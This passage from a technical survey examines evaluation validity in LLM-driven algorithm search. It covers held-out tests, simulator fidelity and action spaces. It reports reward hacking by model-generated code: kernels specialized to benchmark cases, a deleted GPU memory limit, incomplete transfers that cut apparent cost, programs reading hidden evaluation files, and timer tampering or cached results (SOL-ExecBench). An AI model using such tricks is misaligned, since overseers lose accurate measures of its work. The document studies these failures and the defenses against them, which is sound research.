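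$$S = (f_1 f_2 f_3)^{1/3}$$

or zero if any output was wrong. A fourth configuration stayed out of the search, and the evaluator ran the final kernel on it once at the end. It might have a new size, a different prime number in the arithmetic, or data with a different distribution. Kernels received these parameters at run time, and the specification told the model to write code that worked for any of them. No prompt asked the model to game the test.

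Of the 65 completed runs, 53 produced a win, meaning a kernel at least 5% faster than the seed on the three measured configurations. On the held-out configuration, 37 of these kernels were correct and again at least 5% faster than the seed. The other 16 (30%) did not transfer. Gallego examined each failure and also found four passes that were partly due to a mistake in the specifications.

| Outcome on the held-out configuration | Wins | Example | Measured | Held-out |
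|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain transferred | 33 | Elliptic-curve sum, Opus 4.7 | 2.70 | 2.71 |
| Passed with code written for a disclosed configuration | 4 | Kyber transform, GPT-5.5 | 3.92 | 4.08 |
| Failed: only the measured path was tuned | 9 | Sumcheck, Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Failed: wrong answer on a path that never ran | 2 | LogUp, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Incorrect |
| Failed: method suited only the measured data | 3 | Bucket sums, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 |
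| Failed: no room for a gain | 2 | Goldilocks transform, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40 | 1.01 |

### How the winning kernels failed

The sumcheck task, a step in many zero-knowledge proofs, multiplies $d$ polynomials. Every measured configuration had $d = 2$. In round 4, Opus 4.7 added a fast path for that value, which it called "the benchmark case" in its explanation. The held-out configuration had $d = 3$ and a different prime, so it took the general path, and speeding up that path would not have raised the score during the search. The kernel ran at 8.14 times the seed's speed on the measured configurations and 0.90 times the seed's speed on the held-out one.

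A kernel can specialize in this way without any branch. For one multiplication task, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared subroutine to use small lookup tables. The measured mode needed three copies of the subroutine per thread and ran 2.10 times as fast as the seed. The held-out mode needed 15 copies, which no longer fit in the GPU's fastest memory, and it ran at 0.34 times the seed's speed. The model never mentioned the held-out mode in ten rounds of reasoning.

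In the LogUp task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote separate arithmetic for two primes, but the search used only one of them. The code for the other prime contained a constant of about nine billion that was off by 5. That code never ran during the search, so the kernel passed every correctness check until the final test. GPT-5.5 used the right constant for the same task, and its kernel was still 27.2 times as fast as the seed on the held-out configuration.

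The bucket task adds up points that fall into numbered buckets. During the search, the points were spread evenly across the buckets. In the held-out data, about 38% of the points fell into one bucket, and a method that assigned each bucket to a single worker lost nearly all its advantage. The overfitting lay in the choice of method, as there was no configuration value for a branch to check.

Gallego classifies two failures as benign. In one, the Goldilocks kernel did improve the computation, but the held-out input was so large that memory speed limited the seed and the new kernel equally.

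### The redaction experiment

The four doubtful passes came from an authoring mistake. Three of the twelve Metal-ZK specifications disclosed the held-out configuration. The specification for Kyber, an encryption standard, said the modulus would be "3329 or 8380417". The search used only 3329, and the held-out test used 8380417. GPT-5.5 wrote a separate routine for each modulus, so the held-out test ran code that the model had written specifically for 8380417.

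To test the effect of disclosing the held-out values, Gallego reran the three tasks with all three models, once with the original specification and once with those values removed. With the original specification, four of the nine winning kernels had a dedicated branch for the held-out configuration. With the values removed, none of those four model-task pairs produced such a branch. The number of kernels that passed the held-out test rose only from seven to eight of nine. In the Keccak hash-function task, the measured and held-out configurations shared a core computation, so a general kernel did well on both without the extra branch.

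For Kyber, the held-out modulus changes the arithmetic. GPT-5.5's kernel ran at 2.31 times the seed's speed with the disclosure and 0.68 times without it, which Gallego interprets as a failure that the disclosure had hidden. That interpretation is plausible but rests on one pair of runs. The other two models showed the opposite pattern on the same task, failing with the disclosure and passing without it. All four branches disappeared, which is stronger evidence than any single change in speed.

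One kernel still had code for the held-out value after the redaction. GPT-5.5 wrote fast versions for a range of hash widths, including the 32 bytes of the final test, which is a standard width that a model can know from public documents. In this case the model tuned every width and the gain transferred, but the example shows why a held-out value from a short public list is a weak test. If no value has a probability above $\mu$ of being the held-out one, and a program has special code for $L$ values, then

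$$\Pr(\text{the program has code for the held-out value}) \le L\mu$$

Only a few moduli are standard for this kind of cryptography, so a program can cover them all with three or four branches. If a size is drawn from about 100,000 nearly equally likely values, four branches have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of including it. The same paper proves a related bound on how far feedback can inflate a score. The guessing argument applies only to programs that name particular values, so random sizes would not have stopped the bucket kernel, which relied on how the data were distributed.

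The choice of held-out values matters even when there are unlimited values to choose from. Two GPT-5.5 kernels had fast paths for grid sizes such as 256 and 1,024. The held-out tests caught both kernels because the test grids measured 192 and 1,536 on a side, which are not powers of two.

### Rules for held-out tests, and how far the evidence goes

Gallego draws six rules from these cases, including checking specifications for disclosed values, treating short public lists as already known, and not relying on instructions. For example, the sumcheck specification forbade building configuration values into the kernel as constants. The winning kernel read $d$ at run time, which complied with the rule, and then branched on it. A text search for such branches is easy and worth doing, but it can't find a slightly wrong constant or a subroutine that uses too much fast memory. The held-out test should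 measure speed as well as correctness, because eight of the nine kernels with a tuned path gave correct answers but ran slower than the seed.

The last rule is to report the reason for each failure along with the rate. Leaving out the two benign cases lowers the 30% to 26%, and counting the four passes with disclosed values as failures raises it to 34%. Neither figure is clearly right, since some of those four kernels might have passed anyway.

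The study used one chip, an Apple M1 Pro, and one run for each pair of task and model. Gallego therefore presents it as evidence that these failures happen and of how they happen, not as a ranking of the models. Even if the 53 wins were independent, a 95% interval for the failure rate would run from about 20% to 44%. In repeats of three Opus 4.7 runs, one kernel transferred again, the sumcheck kernel failed again by almost the same margin but through a different specialization, and the multiplication kernel's win did not recur. An AI model assigned the failure types, with human review. A second AI grader, working without the first grades, agreed on 15 of 21 cases, and most of the disagreements concerned borderline types. Each task also had only one held-out configuration, so some kernels that passed might fail on another.

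### When specialization is ordinary engineering

An engineer could object that much of this is good practice, since people have long tuned programs to the cases they expect. Krid and colleagues note that database components optimized for particular customers' workloads are already in production. *Vulcan* (2025) makes specialization the purpose of its LLM-driven search. A company whose proofs always have $d = 2$ would benefit from a sumcheck kernel that runs eight times as fast.

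The objection is right about that company, and often about users with mixed workloads as well. Suppose the seed spends a share $p$ of its running time on the measured kind of case. A new kernel is $a$ times as fast there and $b$ times as fast elsewhere, with $b$ below 1. It saves time overall if

$$p > \frac{1/b - 1}{1/b - 1/a}$$

For the sumcheck kernel, with $a = 8.14$ and $b = 0.90$, the threshold is 11%. GPT-5.5's kernel for three-dimensional Fourier transforms ran at 2.95 times the seed's speed on the measured sizes and 0.23 times on the held-out one, so the measured sizes would have to take up at least 84% of the running time. Using the seed for every case that wasn't measured would remove most of the loss in both examples. The LogUp kernel gives wrong answers for the other prime, so no value of $p$ would justify using it if that prime ever occurs.

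Specialization helps only if the conditions a candidate is tuned to will recur. Code can be tuned to Kyber's modulus, 3329, because the modulus will be the same next year. A policy tuned to the quirks of last March's spot prices gains nothing in future, since those prices won't return in the same order. Any claim about the candidate also has to match the range of cases in which it improved. The search made the sumcheck kernel eight times as fast for $d = 2$, but the specification required a kernel that handled any degree, and the kernel became slightly worse in the one other case tested.

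### Choosing search, validation and final workloads

The evidence supports keeping three sets of workloads. Scores and feedback from the search set guide the generator, the validation set helps people choose among finalists, and the final set tests the chosen candidate.

1. Before the search, write down the intended use: which cases will occur and how often, which rare ones would do serious harm, and which parameter values the candidate must handle. If the use is narrow, say so, and let the generator specialize to it.

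2. Divide the data by source, keeping whole regions, months or programs together. Two traces from the same week in the same region may be nearly identical, and putting one in the search set and the other in the final set would make the final test too easy.

3. Build a search set that is small but varied, with a few cases from every known pattern. Running everything on every candidate is expensive. Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms*, found that evaluation usually took the largest share of time and computing, so more thorough tests meant fewer rounds of search. In *AdaEva* (2026), searches that ran the full pool of cases on every candidate completed the fewest rounds and improved little on unseen cases as the budget grew. Adapting the number of cases during the search worked better than any fixed number.

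4. Use the validation set to compare several finalists, and don't show its results to the generator. The cache designs in *Agentic Architect* are a reason to keep more than the top scorer. Once people have chosen a candidate by its validation score, that score is no longer a fully independent estimate of its quality.

5. Keep the final set out of everything the generator can read. *From Intents to Algorithms* (2026), a search for rules that allocate capacity in transport networks, withholds both the test scenarios and any record of performance on them. Search the prompts and specifications for the held-out values as well. Draw sizes at random from a wide range so that most are not round numbers, change the distribution of the data, combine features that the search tested separately, and include the rare cases from step 1.

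6. Decide in advance what result would reject the candidate, then run the final set once, measuring correctness and performance against both the seed and the best existing design. If the candidate fails, find out why before deciding whether the failure matters for the intended use. If the search then resumes with that knowledge, move the old final set into validation and collect a new one.

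## When the evaluator is a simulator

A simulator that leaves out something important can give wrong scores even on good workloads. Most ADRS searches use simulators anyway, partly because real systems are slow to test. *AI-Driven Research for Databases* (Cheng, Ng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Testing a new rule for what to keep in memory requires recompiling the database (3 minutes), loading the test data (30 minutes) and running the queries (30 minutes). At over an hour per candidate, a search with hundreds of rounds would take weeks. Simulators can be slow too. *ArchAgent* (2026), a search for better processor caches, reports that simulating one design for a multi-core processor can take 12 to 24 hours.

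Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the behavior of the real system. Every simulator omits a great deal, so it should be judged by whether it keeps the behavior that affects the choice between candidates. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng et al.) says that the fidelity a search needs depends on the solutions it explores as well as on the system. An omission, such as the missing fee for moving jobs, can be harmless among early candidates and misleading among later ones.

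### Accurate predictions and correct rankings

Suppose design A takes 100 ms to answer a request and design B takes 110 ms. A simulator that adds 20 ms to both predicts 120 and 130 ms, so it still correctly ranks A as faster. Another simulator predicts A's time exactly but omits 25 ms from B's, perhaps because only B sends data over a network and the simulator leaves out network delay. It predicts 100 and 85 ms, so it wrongly ranks B as faster, even though its average error is only 12.5 ms, compared with 20 ms for the first simulator.

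If $T$ is the true time and $E$ the simulator's error, A comes out ahead when

$$E_A - E_B < T_B - T_A$$

The right side is 10 ms here. The left side is 0 when the errors are equal and 25 ms when the simulator understates B's performance.

Cheng, Ng and colleagues found such a reversal in PostgreSQL's estimates of query cost. They compared two methods for choosing indexes, the structures that help a database find data quickly. DB2Advis cut the estimated cost by 49.7% and Extend by 42.6%, but DB2Advis increased actual latency by 8%. Among other faults, the cost model adds the cost of a disk read even when the data is already in memory.

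Robotics researchers have measured this problem more directly. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kadian and colleagues ran nine navigation models on a real robot and in a simulated replica of the laboratory, made from a scan. The correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.18, and the simulator ranked nine of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order. After the researchers tuned the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844. Counting reversals gives a swap between two nearly equal models the same weight as a swap between the best and the worst. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a measure that penalizes each reversal by the size of the gap between the two models' real-world performance.

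More accurate predictions don't guarantee that a simulator will produce better policies. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied a neural network that predicts a four-legged robot's next state and serves as a simulator for training walking policies. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the network on new data. All 18 predicted more accurately than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed. During policy training, the network runs for 100 steps on its own predictions, so small errors can build up. Singh ran the final test in a self-built physics model, not on a robot.

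### SIRIS: can AI models tell when a simulator's error matters?

*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho et al., 2026) tested whether 13 AI models could recognize when an error in a simulator changes the best choice. The reference was a simulator of LLM serving, the software that spreads users' requests over GPUs. Each altered copy had one of seven changes, such as a wrong formula for looking up costs. In each problem, a model saw four designs, a workload, and an altered simulator's code and predictions, and had to choose the design with the lowest latency. The model could read the files but not run anything, and it was not told what had changed.

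The 58 problems form 29 pairs. The two problems in a pair have the same designs, alteration and simulator recommendation (the design with the best predicted latency), and differ only in workload. The reference simulator also ranks the recommended design first on one workload (an "upheld" problem), but ranks another design first on the other (an "overturned" problem).

In one pair of simulators, the original makes all transfers leaving a GPU share that GPU's single network connection, while the altered version gives every two GPUs their own link. The table shows latencies in seconds for two designs, one that moves half-finished requests to less busy GPUs and one that leaves them where they are.

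| Workload | Design | Altered simulator | Reference simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | Move requests | 2.826 | 3.030 |
| Upheld | Leave them | 3.465 | 3.465 |
| Overturned | Move requests | 1.649 | 2.056 |
| Overturned | Leave them | 1.816 | 1.816 |

On the workload where the result was upheld, the alteration hides 0.20 seconds of delay, too little to change the winner. Documents are twice as long in the workload where the result was overturned, so the alteration hides 0.41 seconds, enough for the wrong design to win.

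Let $U$ and $O$ be a model's accuracy on upheld and overturned problems, in percent. Hwang and colleagues define judgment $J$ and disposition $D$ as

$$J = \frac{U + O}{2}, \qquad D = \frac{U - O}{2}$$

Judgment ($J$) is overall accuracy. Disposition ($D$) runs from −50 to +50 and is positive when the model does better when the simulator's recommendation is right than when it is wrong. A model that always follows the simulator has $U = 100$ and $O = 0$, so $J = 50$ and $D = +50$.

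| Model | Upheld | Overturned | Judgment | Disposition | Judgment with the reference simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92 | 99 | 95 | −3 | 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79 | 93 | 86 | −7 | 100 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77 | 56 | 67 | +10 | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94 | 37 | 66 | +29 | 99 |
| Always follow | 100 | 0 | 50 | +50 | 100 |

The other nine models scored between 49 and 63, and every model scored between 20 and 37 without a simulator. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 had almost the same judgment but made different mistakes. GPT-6 Sol usually kept the simulator's choice even when it was wrong, while Grok 4.7 overrode more of both the bad and the good recommendations. It even rejected some correct recommendations from the reference simulator because it treated the measured costs as unreliable.

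About a quarter of the responses that identified the alteration still chose the wrong design. On the overturned workload in the table, Gemini 3.8 Flash estimated that moving requests would take about 2.02 seconds and correctly switched designs. On the upheld workload, it cited severe network contention without estimating the delay, and wrongly switched again. GPT-6.1 Sol estimated about 3.03 seconds for the same workload and kept the right design. It is useful for both people and models to estimate how much a known omission affects each candidate.

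After each first choice, the researchers asked the model to review it and name any limitation that mattered. Across all 13 models, the reviews corrected 179 choices and introduced 50 new errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made 31 corrections and 10 new errors, which raised its judgment score by 12 points, while GPT-5.6 Terra made 17 corrections and 15 new errors and gained only 1 point. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol improved mainly by accepting good recommendations they had first rejected. The models could also open files they had skipped, so some of the gain may come from reading more rather than reconsidering.

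The reference was itself a simulator, so a "correct" design might not be the fastest on real GPUs. The researchers also built the problems so that exactly half of the recommendations fail, so the score of 50 does not indicate how often recommendations from ordinary simulators fail. The score does describe many search loops, which always follow their simulator because they keep whatever scores highest.

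### Candidates that no one has checked

Comparing a simulator with reality before a search can cover only the designs that exist at that point. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, use a fluorescent protein to show what may happen once the search begins. They trained a low-compute model to predict brightness from variants close to the natural protein, then used it without further training to search for brighter ones. As the search moved away from the training data, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

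*ArchAgent* describes an evolved cache policy that seemed to beat a leading human design by 3% to 4% in ChampSim, a hand-written simulator. The gain came from letting some writes skip the cache, which ChampSim doesn't support, so those writes vanished without any performance penalty. ChampSim contained a check for this, but the compiler removed it from the fast version that the search used. *CHIA* (2026), a framework for AI-driven hardware research, adds that ChampSim can't give reliable figures for power or chip area, so a design that uses too much of either can still win.

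### Updating a cheap evaluator with real results

Cheng, Ng and colleagues corrected their database simulators by alternating between simulated searches and measurements on a real database. In each of five rounds, the system ran 50-iteration searches in simulators, implemented the best policies in PostgreSQL, measured their performance there, and had an LLM revise the simulators using the results. Early simulators scored only the hit rate. The measurements showed that this left out the time spent writing changed pages back to disk, which is about 200 microseconds per page, compared with about 20 for a sequential read. Once the simulator included that time, the search favored policies that discard unchanged pages. In PostgreSQL, the final policy had a hit rate up to 19.8% higher than the best existing method and reduced disk traffic by 11.4%.

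Janus applies a similar idea to tasks with a fixed budget of expensive evaluations:

1. An LLM writes several small scoring programs, using what it knows about the field. Janus fits their adjustable numbers to the real results so far.
2. The search proposes candidates, and the scoring programs rank them.
3. Janus picks candidates for real evaluation by their predicted quality, the uncertainty of the prediction and how different they are from earlier candidates. From time to time it also sends one that it hasn't ranked, in case all the scoring programs share a blind spot.
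4. Only candidates with a valid real result can become parents.
5. Each result changes how much Janus trusts the scoring programs that recommended the candidate. After a batch of results, Janus refits the leading programs and chooses again which ones to use.

Janus selects scoring programs mainly by whether they rank the best candidates in their top few, because ranking bad candidates accurately does little to improve a search. When Liu and colleagues instead selected programs by rank correlation over all candidates, the final improvement was 38% smaller on an optical design task but only 3% smaller on a network task.

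Janus was tested against an ordinary search that sent its candidates straight to the real evaluator, with three runs per task. To reach 99% of the ordinary search's final improvement, Janus needed 32 evaluations instead of 82 for battery charging, 100 instead of 222 for network queues, 40 instead of 48 for the optical design, 3 instead of 15 for a chemical reactor, and 5 instead of 29 for stocking perishable goods. The reduction is 59.1% when averaged over the tasks, and the total number of evaluations fell by 55%, from 396 to 180. The scoring programs also improved. On 40 later candidates, a measure of how well they ranked the top three (1 is perfect) rose from 0.69 to 0.97 for batteries and from 0 to 0.69 for network queues.

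However, the "real" evaluators in these five tasks were detailed simulations. The battery task, for example, used a physical model in place of battery cells, which take about four days to test. Janus is therefore good evidence that a low-compute evaluator can track a detailed simulation, but not that the simulation matches reality. Janus changes only the low-compute evaluator and leaves the final measure fixed, which avoids some of the problems of changing an evaluator during a search.

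### Staged evaluation and its blind side

Staged evaluation runs quick tests on many candidates and passes the survivors on to slower, more faithful tests. *Let the Barbarians In* suggests starting with a simple cost model, followed by increasingly detailed simulators, an emulator and finally the real system. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), a position paper, proposes five tiers for processor design. It describes the last tier, which includes hardware prototypes, as often unnecessary because the field accepts detailed simulation. ChampSim's vanishing writes are a reason to be more careful about skipping that tier when the designs come from a search.

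Later stages can expose a bad candidate that an early stage passed, but they never test a good one that it rejected. *SimFusion* (2026), a search for situations in which self-driving software fails, used more detailed simulators to recheck every failure found in its simpler ones. This removes false alarms but can't recover failures that the simpler simulators missed.

A simple model shows how large the risk is. Suppose a cheap stage keeps the top 10% of 1,000 candidates, and its scores and the true values follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The best candidate typically lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, and the cutoff is at 1.28, so the best one survives with probability of roughly

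$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{3.24\rho - 1.28}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the correlation of 0.844 from Kadian's tuned robot simulator, this is over 99%. It drops to 65% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 24% at 0.18, the figure before tuning.

The model treats errors as random, which is optimistic when a design is good because of something the simulator omits. The first PostgreSQL simulator didn't show which data the running queries would soon need, so the search couldn't discover policies that use this information. Noise can also cause the search to lose good designs. On a network task with random start times, GEPA's quick first test rejected 89% to 97% of proposals, some of them valid.

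An early stage is safest when it rejects only clear failures, such as programs that crash or break a hard limit. If it must also rank candidates, it should pass on a large share of them, plus a few of the rest chosen at random.

### When to compare with reality, and on which candidates

There is no standard interval between real tests, since one may take a minute or a week. Before the search, it makes sense to compare the simulator with reality on several existing designs that work in different ways, including some poor ones. Some real measurements should not be used to tune the simulator. In *SIMAUTHOR* (Wang, Piao and colleagues, 2026), an LLM wrote and revised simulators of medical recordings. For one heart condition, the simulator that scored best during the search got only 0.204 on an independent measure, below the first draft's 0.317. Another simulator from the same search got 0.789.

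A reasonable default is to measure the best policies after each 50-iteration search, as the database study did. A candidate should get an extra test if its score jumps or it uses a mechanism that no tested design has used. Very small gains also need an extra test. In *AgentServeSim* (2026), where a serving simulator guides the search, one evolved policy cut average completion time by 0.5%. A simulator can support a gain of that size only if its errors for the evolved policy and the policy it was compared with differ by less than 0.5%. The evolved policies run unchanged in the real serving software, so a direct comparison is easy.

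Each comparison should include the current best candidate, a few runners-up, the baseline and some candidates that the simulator rejected. *EmbedGym* (2026), which emulates small devices so that AI agents can write software for them, took one program that passed in the emulator and one that failed for each of 30 tasks, and ran them on real hardware. Including the failing programs made it possible to detect good programs that the emulator had wrongly rejected. The emulator and the hardware agreed on 59 of the 60 programs, which is reassuring, although the 95% interval for the disagreement rate extends to about 9%.

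Real tests can also correct a simulated score. *Physical AI* describes a method that runs a few trials both in simulation and on the robot, estimates the simulator's bias from these pairs, and uses it to correct the score from a much larger set of simulated trials. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. In a smaller set of paired trials, it succeeds 75% of the time in simulation and 60% on the robot. The simulator overestimates success by 15 percentage points in these pairs, so the corrected estimate is 65%. The method needs 20% to 25% fewer hardware trials than hardware testing alone to produce a confidence interval of similar width. The correction applies only to the policy and conditions in the paired trials, so a new top-scoring policy that works differently needs new paired trials.

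## The action space: what candidates may change and do

Even a perfectly accurate simulator gives meaningless scores if a candidate can rewrite the rules or look up the answers. Validity also depends on the action space, which has two parts. The edit scope is what the generator may change, such as one function, a marked region of a file or the whole file. The run-time permissions are what a candidate may read, write or call while the evaluator runs it. Limiting the edit scope doesn't limit the run-time permissions, because even a one-line edit can add code that opens any file the process can access.

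Let $A$ be the set of programs that the action space allows, and $R$ the set that would be acceptable in real use. The search returns a program $\hat{c}$ from $A$. If $\hat{c}$ is outside $R$, perhaps because it ignores a memory limit, its score is no evidence about the target quantity $T$. If it is inside $R$, it falls short of the best acceptable design $c^*$ by

$$T(c^*) - T(\hat{c}) = \Big[T(c^*) - \max_{c \in A \cap R} T(c)\Big] + \Big[\max_{c \in A \cap R} T(c) - T(\hat{c})\Big]$$

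The first bracket is the shortfall caused by an action space that is too narrow, and more searching cannot reduce it. The second comes from errors in the scores and from stopping the search early.

### When the generator can edit too much

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng et al.) describes two failures of full-file rewriting. In Prism, which places LLMs on GPUs, the file also held the GPU memory limit. The model deleted the limit, and the new program ignored the resulting error and kept running. In Cloudcast, the model was supposed to improve only the function that chooses paths through the network. Able to edit the whole file, it wrote a program that left some of the data unsent, which cut the apparent cost by 90%. The evaluator correctly added up the charges for this incomplete transfer. A check that all the data had arrived would also have caught the failure.

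A common precaution is to put markers in the source file around the code that the model may change. The model returns an edit, called a diff, that gives the old text and its replacement. If the memory limit lies outside the markers, no permitted edit can delete it. Cheng and colleagues call this "correctness by construction", since the generator can't produce the violation and the evaluator doesn't have to detect it.

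The markers work only if software enforces them. In the version of OpenEvolve used for *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, nothing enforced the markers, and the search rewrote code outside them. Lange and colleagues explain that ShinkaEvolve checks each proposal for changes to protected code and asks the model for another if it finds any. It protects the same code when the model rewrites a whole file, so the protection doesn't depend on diffs. Code outside the markers is safe under diffs only if the framework has such a check, though Cheng and colleagues treat diffs as enough.

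### What a candidate can do while it runs

The load-balancing task EPLB shows why limiting what candidates may edit is not enough. The evaluator scores a placement of experts on the next recorded workload, so a candidate has to predict the load. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), a search run mostly by an agent, the agent could not read the file with that workload, but the programs it submitted could. Programs that read the file raised the balance score from 0.25 to 0.44. Rejecting programs that contained certain keywords did not prevent this, because code can refer to a file indirectly. The higher score is not evidence of how well a program would work on a live system, where the next workload doesn't exist yet.

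In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) counted several kinds of run-time exploit. Their NVIDIA benchmark contains 235 GPU programming problems drawn from 124 AI models. They ran an AI optimizer on all the problems, and their checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5%).

| Class of exploit | Rejected | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing at lower numerical precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
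| Tampering with the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Doing work where the timer does not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning a saved result instead of computing it | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

The last row is the remainder, assuming each submission is counted only once. It includes programs that stopped doing the computation after passing the first correctness check.

Lower precision is the least clear-cut class. Lin and colleagues permit it on some problems if the results stay within tight tolerances, so the count depends partly on those tolerances. In the other classes, which make up 8.1% of submissions, the score is less connected to the target quantity. For example, if a program has altered the clock, its measured time is unrelated to its speed. The overall rate comes from one optimizer, whose agents could build on each other's accepted programs, and it includes only the exploits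 that the checks caught. It is good evidence that these exploits are common enough to plan for, but the rates for other generators may be very different.

Whether an action is an exploit can depend on what the score is meant to show. Calling an existing library is fine if the aim is a fast program, but not if the score is meant to show that the AI system can write fast code itself. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests that ability in Triton, a language for GPU programs. Its evaluator scans each submission for forbidden calls, runs it normally, and then runs it again with the submitted GPU code replaced by an empty function. If the output stays the same, it did not depend on the submitted GPU code. On NVIDIA chips, the evaluator also looks for traces of the Triton code in the hardware's execution record. These checks caught 13 shortcuts when models had one attempt per problem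 and 30 when they had five. The second run alone would miss a program whose GPU code did a trivial but necessary part of the computation and left the rest to a library, because removing that part would change the output.

### Separating the candidate from the evaluator

The basic defense is to compute the score in a process where the candidate's code never runs. If the candidate and evaluator share a process, the candidate can change the scoring functions or print a result that appears to come from the evaluator. *AgentDiscover* therefore runs the candidate in one process, takes only its proposed solution, and scores that solution in another. The solution's format also matters, because loading some formats can execute code. On a table-reordering task, the evaluator at first accepted the table in such a format, so loading it could run the candidate's code inside the scoring process. The researchers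 then restricted the format to plain data.

Separating a candidate from the timer is harder, because GPU timers usually run alongside the code they measure. Lin and colleagues start a new process for every submission so that one program can't affect the next. They also check before and after execution that the timing functions haven't changed. An AI model reviews the source code for exploits that the automatic checks might miss, and a person reviews any program before it becomes a new baseline.

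The evaluator's files should be inaccessible to the candidate, or at least read-only. In *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), which tests agents on processor design, an agent can edit and run code in its own workspace, but the official simulator, workloads and baselines are outside that workspace. The agent may alter a local copy of the simulator, but a score from that copy never counts.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) applies the same principle to whatever an agent leaves behind when it finishes. Its system, SplitBench, transfers the agent's work in these steps:

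1. It compares the files in the folders meant for the agent's work with a clean original copy.
2. It lists each changed file with a digest, a short code computed from the contents, and enforces limits on the number and total size of the files. It leaves out the agent's test files and compiled code.
3. It applies the listed changes to a fresh copy of the original and evaluates the result.

Programs still running in the agent's environment stay there. SplitBench assumes that the agent may have compromised the software that collects the files, but this doesn't help the agent, because a list that passes the checks can contain only files the agent could have written anyway.

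Each run should also start from a fresh state. The load-balancing program that saved its answers during the warm-up got its score from state left over from earlier runs. Lin and colleagues clear the GPU's cache before each timed run and copy the inputs to new memory addresses, so a program can't recognize an input by its location. The input values should change too, because a program could still recognize an input by them. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, offers a second correctness trial with new inputs, but its default leaderboard setup runs only one trial.

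The strongest protection for hidden data is to keep it off the machine or out of the file system that the candidate can see. *AgentDiscover* solved its EPLB problem by giving candidates an empty folder in place of the private one. It also stopped passing their printed output and error messages to the generator, since these could carry hidden data into the next prompt. Gao and colleagues release 20 test cases for each task and keep another 80 on the server. A candidate must see the input it is working on, so SplitBench releases only the current test case and never the expected answers.

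A stated protection may not match what the software does. *CORAL* (2026), which describes a multi-agent search system, reports that the system copies its scoring code to a private folder that agents can't access. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) found that CORAL's default session gave every agent read access to the scoring code, and that its standard instructions pointed agents to that code. The two papers may describe different versions. *Where Autonomy Belongs* protected its own runs by telling agents not to read the code and adding software that blocked attempts. Trying to open the protected files from an ordinary candidate before the search begins takes a few minutes and would reveal such a gap.

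As *ArchEval v0.5* points out, an isolated agent can still overfit to the feedback or exploit a difference between the metric and the real design goal. It can also submit a program that doesn't match its own explanation.

### When the action space is too narrow

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) measured how much a narrow action space can worsen results. It compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. One of the simpler methods asks an LLM for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other shows the LLM a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, without favoring those with high scores.

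On a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods improved the best earlier result from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem to cover a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482 on the same budget. If 0.3521 was the limit of the original space, the restriction had made the best possible score at least 0.0039 worse, far more than the 0.0002 gained by searching within it. The new formulation was also easier to optimize, so the extra functions may not explain the whole improvement. The methods do not all reach the same limit on every problem. For the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one in eleven dimensions, the three methods found at most 438, while AlphaEvolve found 593, probably with a much larger budget.

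An evaluator can also forbid techniques that the real system allows. Lin and colleagues ban CUDA streams, which let a GPU do several jobs at once, because programs used them to hide work from the timer. They acknowledge that the ban may prevent candidates from matching everything their baseline does, but they accept this limitation because large LLM computations usually gain little from streams. Gao and colleagues restrict the equivalent feature on Huawei's chips because they can't yet monitor it reliably. Both decisions are sensible, but the winning program is then only the fastest one found without concurrent streams, and an engineer who can use them may write a faster one.

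Some restrictions, such as the limits on an online transaction scheduler, belong in the action space because the real system imposes them. Cheng and colleagues found better schedules without those limits, but those schedules solve only the offline problem.

The action space also depends on the level of abstraction, meaning which ready-made functions and internal details the generator can work with. On EPLB, Cheng and colleagues found that replacing custom operations with ones from PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, gave only trivial speed-ups. They suggest restricting library access when the aim is a new algorithm. But their fastest EPLB program got much of its speed by replacing loops with PyTorch operations on whole arrays, so a broad ban on the library could have excluded it.

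On Cloudcast, when the prompt exposed the simulator's internals and its code for managing state, the model spent rounds adjusting them instead of improving the paths. Cheng and colleagues recommend showing only the function to improve and a few helpers, such as one that builds the network with its prices. This should save rounds, though none of their searches beat the human design on this task.

A small edit scope also excludes designs that need coordinated changes in several places. A new network protocol, for example, may require changes to both the sender and the receiver. If the generator can edit only the sender, the search can't test that protocol, so its failure to find an improvement isn't evidence against the protocol.

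### Restricted edits or free rewrites

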